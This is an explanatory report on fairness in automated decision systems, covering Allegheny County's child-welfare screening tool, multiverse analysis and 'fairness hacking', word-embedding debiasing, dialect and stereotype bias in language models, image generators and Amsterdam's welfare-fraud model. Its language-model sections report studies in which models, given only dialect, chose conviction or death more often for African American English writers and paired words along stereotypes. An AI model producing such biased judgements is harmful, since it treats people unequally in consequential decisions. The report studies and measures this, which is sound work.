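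The developers of the Allegheny score ranked the predicted probabilities for children in their test data and divided the list into 20 equal parts, so each score covers 5 per cent of records. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted probability would have been in the top 5 per cent of reports from 2010 to 2014. Judges remove fewer than half of the children with that score, but a screener could easily think the risk was much higher. The starting point of the high-risk band is also a choice. Starting it at 18 puts 15 per cent of the children in the test data in the band, while starting it at 20 would put 5 per cent there.

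The next setting uses one child's score for the whole household. The auditors imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's low score. Under its actual rule, the 15-year-old's score means that the screener sees "high-risk protocol" and the default is to investigate.

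Taking the maximum also changes what a score means. If 15 per cent of children score 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, the chance that a household with *k* children has at least one such score would be:

1 − 0.85^k

If each child had an independent 15 per cent chance of scoring as high-risk, a household with three children would have a 39 per cent chance that at least one did. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to be labelled high-risk. When each child kept their own score, the auditors found similar shares of Black and non-Black children at every score except 1 and 20. When each household was given the highest score of any child in it, 33 per cent of Black households were high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households also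 scored higher than other households of the same size.

One reasonable argument for the household rule is that showing only the alleged victim's score could hide a sibling in greater danger. The county's staff already had to assess every child on a report, and the tool's documentation calls the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". But these reasons don't justify showing the screener one number instead of three. The developers had also tested the model mainly on individual children, although the county uses it on households. When the auditors tested it on households, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false positives and wider racial gaps.

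The third setting is the use of records that never lapse. The model includes features for whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A night in jail counts even without a conviction, and nothing a parent does later can remove it.

| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
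|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The auditors retrained the model without these permanent records. Like the developers, they measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random child whom a judge later removed above a random child who stayed at home, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Among reports that listed five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. With the retrained model, the gap was 15.6 points.

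The county could therefore have dropped these records with almost no loss of accuracy, but that would have removed only about a tenth of the gap, probably because the remaining features contain much of the same information. This is better evidence that the developers had a free choice than that their choice caused most of the gap.

For an individual family, a single feature can matter more. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using the county's mental-health or addiction services. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a household from 15 to 18 and make investigation the default. Parents who pay for private treatment probably have no such record.

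### The county's defence

The county argues that people should compare the tool with what came before it. According to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, screeners working without the tool had screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. They had access to the same records but no time to read them all and no standard way to weigh them. The risk levels in these figures appear to come from the model's own predictions. If so, the figures show that screeners and the model often disagreed, but not which was right.

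Better evidence comes from California, where researchers including Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared a model like Allegheny's with Structured Decision Making, a questionnaire that staff fill in by hand. About two-thirds of American states use some version of the questionnaire. The researchers took the 7 per cent of children at highest risk according to the model, and a group of the same size at highest risk according to the questionnaire. Investigators confirmed an allegation of abuse for 33.0 per cent of the model's group and 12.8 per cent of the questionnaire's.

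Before launching the tool, the county asked for an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. They accepted that the model would make mistakes and that its data contained racial disparities. But screeners' decisions had the same faults, and the reviewers thought that not using the most accurate method available would raise serious ethical issues. The county agreed in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017). It added that an investigation is meant to protect children rather than punish parents, and gives staff another chance to catch an error. It saw no consent or privacy problem, because screeners could already open every record the model used.

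Accuracy is a good reason to prefer the tool to unaided judgement, but it doesn't help in choosing between two versions with AUCs of 0.739 and 0.737. The privacy argument also conflicts with the county's main reason for building the tool, which was that screeners could not in practice use all those records.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and received no reply. In Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a county spokesman declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms, but the county defended using data related to disability on the grounds that it can help predict outcomes and that disabled parents may need extra support. Putnam-Hornstein similarly told ABA Journal that every child-welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or by computer, considered parents' mental health and drug use, and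 that the tool was "advisory only". "Advisory" describes the middle scores better than the high-risk protocol, under which an investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes.

The tool has outlasted these disputes. In late October 2026, the county's website still described it as in use.

### What screeners do with the score

Screeners and supervisors often disagree with the tool. They followed its default to investigate in 61 per cent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A separate study of the tool's early use found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults.

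For some time after the launch, a software fault made the system return zeros for some records, so some families received incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had the details of the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Most of the errors were small, however, so the study is weaker evidence about what staff would do with a badly wrong score.

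Screeners interviewed by other researchers did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted, and some ran it repeatedly with slightly different details to find out. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and took no account of context. If screeners elsewhere do the same, the cut-offs for the extreme bands matter more than the model's accuracy in the middle of the scale.

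### Racial disparities with and without screeners

Because workers can override it, a tool can recommend unequal treatment without making the final decisions more unequal. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared the rates at which the county investigated Black and White children with the rates the tool alone would have produced.

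| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

County officials called the simulation "hypothetical", according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. They are right that the tool never decides alone. The simulation also assumed that the county would investigate every household with a high score, which would cover 58 per cent of all children, while the mandatory rule at the time covered only 26 per cent. But the mandatory rule alone would have produced a gap of 11.7 points. The gap could widen if managers discouraged staff from overriding the tool, so the freedom to override it is also an important setting.

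The county relies on studies that report larger improvements. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises an evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford University, a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. The percentages below are reductions in the original gap between Black and White children, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

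| Study | Gap in investigations | Gap in cases opened | Gap in removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Allegheny County | 32% | 92%* | 100% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County | 46%* | 91%* | 73%* |
| Randomised trial, Colorado | 50%* | not reported | not reported |

Rittenhouse and colleagues allowed for other changes over time by using reports that the tool did not score as a comparison:

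effect of the tool = change in the gap for scored reports − change in the gap for unscored reports

They estimated that the gap in removals among investigated children fell from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The county describes this study as independent, but two of its three authors helped to build the tool. The Stanford team had not helped to build it, but their data covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county had changed other screening rules when it introduced the tool. Their earlier evaluation, in 2019, also found smaller racial gaps in the cases opened, partly because the county opened more cases for White children. It found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, one of the county's aims, but only 11 had handled enough calls to test this.

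De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found no significant change in disparities. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that in a Colorado field experiment, access to a similar tool cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, but it calls the estimates imprecise. The studies give little reason to think that the Allegheny tool widened the racial gap in the county's decisions. The tool probably narrowed the gap, by an amount that depends heavily on the period and the method.

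### Nine decisions, 61,440 models

In Allegheny County, whether the tool or the screeners who used it appeared more accurate depended on how researchers prepared the data. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been accurate 51.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent for the screeners. The county then sent them corrected data and recommended different rules for which reports to exclude. In the new analysis, the screeners were more accurate, at 50.4 per cent compared with 48.4 per cent for the tool alone.

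Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such decisions can matter. They trained models on American census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable options for every decision, then run the analysis with every combination.

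| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as features | 4 |
| Whether to drop certain racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numbers such as age | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to use | 4 |
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 4 |
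| Where to set the threshold | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. For each one, Simson and colleagues calculated the *equalized odds difference* between racial groups:

equalized odds difference = the larger of (highest − lowest true positive rate) and (highest − lowest false positive rate)

A value of 0 means all groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A value of 1 means at least one of these rates is 0 per cent for one group and 100 per cent for another. The hiring model in the background section would score 0, because both rates were the same for groups A and B.

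Across the 61,440 models, the fairness metric covered its whole possible range, from 0 to 1. It was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so a developer could often have found a model with a better fairness score and similar accuracy. How the data was split into training and test sets had the most influence, though few people would regard that as a decision about fairness. The split alone explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in the metric, and its interaction with the threshold explained another 31.3 per cent. One threshold gave the best average fairness under three ways of splitting the data and the worst under the fourth.

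Part of this spread probably comes from very small groups. The metric compares the two most different groups, however few people they contain, and the smallest racial category made up 0.01 per cent of the data. If the test set contains only two insured people from that category, the category's true positive rate must be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model that gives everybody the same answer scores 0 on the metric, although it is useless. The range from 0 to 1 therefore reflects the metric's weaknesses as well as real differences between models.

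### Selecting a favourable evaluation

In a second study, Simson and colleagues varied only how they tested each finished model. They compared all racial groups separately or combined every minority into one group, kept or excluded certain small groups, and tested on the full data or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only or citizens only. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest values of the metric were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the original test and a perfect 0 in another.

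Combining groups can hide a disparity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70 per cent of insured White people, 90 per cent of insured people in group B and 50 per cent of those in group C, with equal false positive rates. When the three groups are compared separately, the equalized odds difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If B and C have equal numbers of insured people, combining them into one minority group gives a rate of 70 per cent and a difference of 0. The developer can then truthfully report a perfect score, even though the model still identifies only 50 per cent of insured people in group C.

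Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such differences "fairness hacking". A company could run all 28 evaluations and publish only the best result. A developer could also produce a misleading score in good faith by following the common practice of combining small groups. A reader who sees a single number can't tell whether either has happened.

Publishing the results of every combination helps readers spot selective reporting. If a company advertises a score of 0 and the other 27 evaluations range up to 0.9, readers can see that the result depends on one way of testing and trace which decision produced it. But the full set of results doesn't show which evaluation is right. A test on Los Angeles alone may be the best one for a system used only there, but a poor one for a national system. Averaging the 28 scores wouldn't solve this, because the average depends on which options the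 researchers listed, and a company could add ten more evaluations on which its model does well. Simson and colleagues also advise against simply picking the model with the best scores for fairness and accuracy.

### Who has the authority to decide

If the data can't settle such choices, government officials have to make them or accept a contractor's decision. Allegheny County held a competitive procurement and community meetings, and its leaders set the rules for the high-risk and low-risk protocols. But the developers chose many of the settings inside the model. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called their threshold for selecting features "rather arbitrary". The ACLU points out that this threshold could have determined whether a mental-health diagnosis or a history of claiming benefits counted against a family, and argues that such decisions are policy and need democratic oversight.

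Officials elsewhere have sometimes been unable to explain the tools they use. The head of Los Angeles County's child-welfare department told the Associated Press that how its algorithm worked was beyond his agency's expertise. A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said the county did not have the list of variables and weights in its own tool. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who worked on both tools, replied that they publish their methods and descriptions of the data for every model in full use. The report on Allegheny's website is 241 pages long. Such detail lets a specialist check the model, as the ACLU did, but it does little to help a parent dispute a score that the county won't disclose.

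The developers left criminal history and postcodes out of their Los Angeles tool because of community concerns about racial bias, but continued to use both in the Pittsburgh area. Oregon's officials based their own tool on the Allegheny model, included the child's race and applied a mathematical "fairness correction", then abandoned the tool in 2022 over concerns about equity. None of these decisions followed from the mathematics, and the public in each place could reasonably have expected a say in them.

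Researchers who held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others found mostly negative views of predictive tools. Participants wanted affected families to have more influence over how agencies use them. The department replied that some of the participants' concerns did not appear justified, and noted that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps.

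Elected officials can't debate every setting in a model with 800 possible features, but they may not need to, because a few decisions can account for most of the effect. In the census study, the data split, the threshold and the combination of the two explained about 77 per cent of the variation in the fairness metric. A county could ask its contractor to run a similar analysis before launch, discuss the most influential choices at a public meeting, and leave the rest to the developers. For Allegheny's tool, those choices would probably include the household maximum, the cut-off at 18 and the rules for overriding it.

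## Removing gender from word embeddings: what a geometric correction leaves behind

Dropping the permanent records from the Allegheny model left most of its racial gap in place, and corrections to language software can be similarly incomplete. In 2016, researchers developed a way to remove gender from the numbers that represent words such as "nurse" and "captain". The correction worked as designed, but two other researchers later recovered most of the gender associations from the corrected numbers.

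### How a word becomes a list of numbers

Programs calculate with numbers, so engineers represent each word by a list of numbers, called a vector. A word embedding is a dictionary of these vectors. To build one, a program reads a large collection of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors are close together. Nobody decides what each number should mean, and most have no clear meaning on their own.

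A vector can be pictured as an arrow. If all the arrows have length 1, the usual measure of similarity between two words is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors' numbers position by position and adds up the results. The dot product is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can use arithmetic to complete "man is to king as woman is to ...". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Arithmetic on its vectors gave "queen" for the analogy above, but it also gave "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer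 as woman is to ...". The occupations closest to "she" included nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those closest to "he" included captain, philosopher and architect.

These associations could affect people if engineers build the embedding into other software. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a search for computer science students finds two web pages identical except for the names John and Mary. The search engine ranks John's page higher because male names are closer to computing terms in the embedding.

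### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues first looked for a direction that represents gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the difference between the vectors in each pair. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They called it *g* and gave it length 1. The dot product of a word's vector *w* with *g* measures how far the word leans towards female or male, and the correction subtracts that part:

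corrected w = w − (w · g) g

The program then rescales the result to length 1. In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, let *g* be (1, 0, 0), so the first number measures gender and positive values are female.

| Word | Original vector | After subtracting the gender part | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
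| captain | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0, 0, −0.8) | (0, 0, −1) |

Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Before the correction, the similarity of "nurse" was 0.96 to "she" and 0 to "he". After it, both are 0.6. All three occupations now score zero on *g*, and each is equally close to "she" and "he".

But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together. Their similarity has fallen only from 0.87 to 0.80, while "captain" has a similarity of 0 to "nurse" and −0.6 to "receptionist". A program that sorted the corrected words into two groups would still put the two female-stereotyped jobs together and "captain" on its own.

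The full method also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that their vectors differ only in the gender component. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had to decide which words should be neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 words that are gendered by meaning, such as "queen". They then used a classifier to extend this list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases, and treated the rest as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. "Nurse", for example, is a job open to anyone, but "to nurse" can also mean to breastfeed.

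To test the correction, the researchers used the embedding to generate 150 analogies between "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge whether each one was stereotyped. The share that at least half of the workers judged stereotyped fell from 19 per cent before the correction to 6 per cent afterwards. The corrected embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed, so the correction had not made the embedding noticeably less useful.

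### Recovering the bias from a word's neighbours

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarity between two neutral words, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They estimated gender's contribution to such a similarity as follows:

gender's share = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

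For "receptionist" and "softball", the share was 67 per cent. In the three-number example, the share for "nurse" and "receptionist" is only (0.872 − 0.8) / 0.872, or 8 per cent. The formula measures only the similarity that disappears when *g* is removed. If two words are similar because both appear in texts about women's work, some of that similarity may lie in the other numbers, and the formula will count it as unrelated to gender.

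Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in this corrected embedding and in another, GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's developers had trained it to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg used each word's position on the gender direction in an uncorrected embedding as the reference for its bias.

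| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary version | GN-GloVe: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the bias of 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the share of its neighbours with a male bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

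Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time in the first two tests. The corrected vector for "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and those neighbours indicated its former bias.

The percentages come from the most strongly gendered words, so they don't describe the whole vocabulary. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any sensible correction would keep close together because their meanings are related. The tests show that a program could recover gender from the corrected vectors. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening CVs might do so, learning from past decisions to prefer words associated with men, but they did not build one to test this.

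Their criticism of the method is still sound. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured direct bias as the average size of neutral words' gender parts, and the correction sets those parts to zero. The correction therefore guarantees a perfect score on that measure, so the score gives no information about bias that the measure misses. The same applies to any correction that targets a particular measure, including reweighting.

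### Erasing all linear information

One technical response is to remove more. The 2016 method took its gender direction from ten hand-picked pairs of words, but later methods calculate what to remove from the data as a whole. *LEACE* (2023) presents one such method, based on a proof about linear classifiers, which make predictions by multiplying each number in a vector by a weight and adding up the results. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. A group's average total depends only on its average vector, so groups with equal average vectors also have equal average totals, whatever the weights. The method finds the smallest change to the vectors, on average, that makes the groups' average vectors equal.

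The researchers tried it on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn the biographies into vectors, and then erased gender from the vectors. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the vectors fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between its true positive rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

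This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees equal average scores for men and women as a whole, but not that the classifier will recognise male and female nurses equally often. Suppose 40 per cent of the women in a dataset and 10 per cent of the men are nurses, and a program gives every nurse a score of 1 and everyone else 0. The women's average is 0.4 and the men's is 0.1. Adding 0.3 to every man's score would equalise the averages while preserving the difference between nurses and others. But male nurses would then score 1.3 and female nurses 1, so anyone who knew that a person was a nurse could tell their gender from the score.

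He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. Whenever the attribute is associated with what the program should predict, erasing it across the whole population either destroys the linear information needed for the prediction or leaves linear traces of the attribute among people with the same true answer. In vectors made from chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis after the researchers had erased that attribute. Their alternative erases the attribute separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure, but by design it leaves whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis.

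The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear programs. If a number in the vector is −1 for half the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for all men, both averages are 0 and a linear classifier learns nothing about gender from it. A program that squares the number can identify everyone's gender. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, so it might have succeeded even after perfect linear erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear program without ruining the data is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the erasure, so a developer still has to test the erasure on new data.

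### Open and hidden bias in language models

Chatbots are much more complicated than word embeddings, and developers usually correct them differently, by training them on people's ratings of their answers. This training, known as human feedback, can discourage openly racist or sexist answers, but two studies of models from 2024 and earlier found that less obvious bias remained.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear speakers of different dialects and judge their character. The researchers gave 12 models, up to GPT-4, texts in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to predict what the writer was like. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning. For example, "I be so happy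 when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up".

When researchers asked openly about African Americans, the strongest associations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced were all positive words, such as "brilliant". When dialect was the only clue, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7 per cent of the African American English texts and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the African American English texts and 22.8 per cent of the others. Courts don't decide cases this way, and most of the 12 models were small and old even in 2024, so these figures are better evidence of an association than of its likely effect on real defendants.

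Comparing GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, suggests why the open and hidden results differed. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words the models openly associated with African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The words they associated with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, not a significant change. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

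Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models for 21 stereotypes with more than 33,000 prompts. On an existing test of open bias, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 per cent of questions that gave too little information to choose between people. The new test asked a model to pair each word in a list with one of two groups. In one response, GPT-4 paired five of seven science subjects with "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects with "girl". The score is:

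score = share of science words paired with "boy" + share of humanities words paired with "girl" − 1

Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no stereotype and 1 means the strongest possible stereotype. Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared. The models also tended to make decisions that matched the stereotypes, such as choosing Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings, although these biases were weaker.

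The word test forces a model to choose even when neither answer makes sense, so it may exaggerate how often a stereotype would appear in ordinary use. Some words are also ambiguous, such as "black", which has negative meanings unrelated to people. The strongest racial associations involved that word, while African names produced weaker ones. The workshop decisions are closer to what a user might ask for.

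### Tests of newer models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on more recent models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They wanted to know whether a model's bias changes when it writes out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning, before it answers.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
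|---|---|---|
| Claude (Opus 4.1) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama (3.3 70B) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can help, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model. For GPT they compared two models, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt, and almost none on skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that people widely recognise the guilt stereotype as harmful, while words such as "dark" and "light" have many other uses. Reasoning didn't produce a similar reduction in associations unrelated to social groups, so it seems to work mainly on stereotypes that a model has already been trained to avoid.

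*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends Hofmann and colleagues' method by having models rate tweets with the same meaning either separately or side by side, and finds more dialect bias in the side-by-side ratings. An employer who checks how a model rates individual applicants could therefore miss a bias that appears when the model ranks them. The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that African American Language made up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, and that filters removed it disproportionately often.

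*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In September and October 2026, the researchers tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, on a pricing task. They changed the customer's name, then stated the customer's ethnicity and gender outright. Across 25,000 responses, they found only small differences between groups.

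That is good evidence about one pricing task, but other results from the same study are reasons not to generalise from it. Jev answered a famous probability puzzle correctly all 500 times, then got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. In another task, describing the same outcomes as losses rather than gains raised the probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points but hardly changed the final choice. A bias test that uses familiar questions, or records only the final choice, could miss similar problems.

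### Correcting image generators

Image generators have to fill in details that a prompt leaves out, including what people look like. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how OpenAI responded when its generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model kept its original associations. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should instead study how the bias develops during training and intervene there, for example by rebalancing the data. The added words may be enough for a user who only wants varied pictures, but they can't help with a prompt that the company didn't foresee.

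In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight older image generators with 47,040 prompts and applied three debiasing methods to one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5. A generator called PixArt produced only young white people when given the prompt "an attractive person". The debiasing methods raised Stable Diffusion's score for unspecified prompts from 86.6 to between 89.2 and 93.4 out of 100. But correcting one characteristic often distorted another, so a method that balances men and women may, for instance, change the mix of ages or races.

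The scores look better than they are. Luo and colleagues compare the shares of each group in the pictures with the shares in a reference population:

score = 100 × (cosine similarity of the two sets of shares + 1) / 2

Cosine similarity is the dot product after rescaling both lists to length 1. Because shares can't be negative, the cosine can't fall below 0 and the score can't fall below 50. If half the reference population are women and a generator draws only women, the cosine is 0.71 and the score is still 85.

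### Should "nurse" be neutral?

Better techniques could solve some of these problems. Developers can add dialect to their feedback data, test models on comparisons as well as single cases, and look for image corrections that don't change other characteristics. Nonlinear traces of gender are also a technical problem, though they are harder to remove.

No technique can determine whether "nurse" ought to be neutral when most nurses are women. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, and that people should correct society instead. They answered that software should at least not amplify society's biases. They recommended erring on the side of neutrality, but accepted that the original associations might be useful statistics in some applications. A hospital choosing among applicants for a nursing job has no good reason to favour women, but a supplier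 estimating how many women's uniforms the hospital will need should use the fact that most nurses are women. The embedding could be identical in both cases, so a developer can only decide whether to correct it by considering how it will be used.

The choice is unusually easy to see in image generators because somebody has to set the target shares. For occupations, Luo and colleagues used American labour statistics, which they describe as practical stand-ins rather than universal targets of fairness. Suppose those statistics showed that 90 per cent of nurses were women. By their formula, a generator that drew women 90 per cent of the time would score 100, one that drew equal numbers of men and women would score 89, and one that drew only women would score 99.7. If the target were equal numbers, the even split would score 100 and the generator that drew only women would score 85. A publisher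 illustrating a report on today's hospitals might prefer the first target, and one producing careers leaflets for schools might prefer the second. For political slant in chatbots, people don't agree on what a neutral answer would be.

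## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a correction that worked in testing and failed in use

The researchers who corrected a word embedding could check the result directly because the vectors stay the same whoever uses them, but a correction to a model that scores people also has to work on future applicants. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that picked out welfare applications for closer review. City staff found that it was biased against migrants and reweighted the training data, after which most of that bias disappeared in tests. When they ran the corrected model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

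*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence of how public-sector AI performs inside the organisations that use it. In Amsterdam, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, obtained several versions of the model. Data-protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this was a first. It describes the method's drawbacks in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed slightly from those in its own bias report.

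### Fewer investigations, better chosen

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

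Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to do the initial screening in place of caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people can end up in debt because they have to repay any money they weren't entitled to.

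The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

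The City of Amsterdam warned its developers in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) that leaving out protected attributes often does not remove bias. For instance, a recent immigrant may have a different history of addresses and benefits from someone born in the city.

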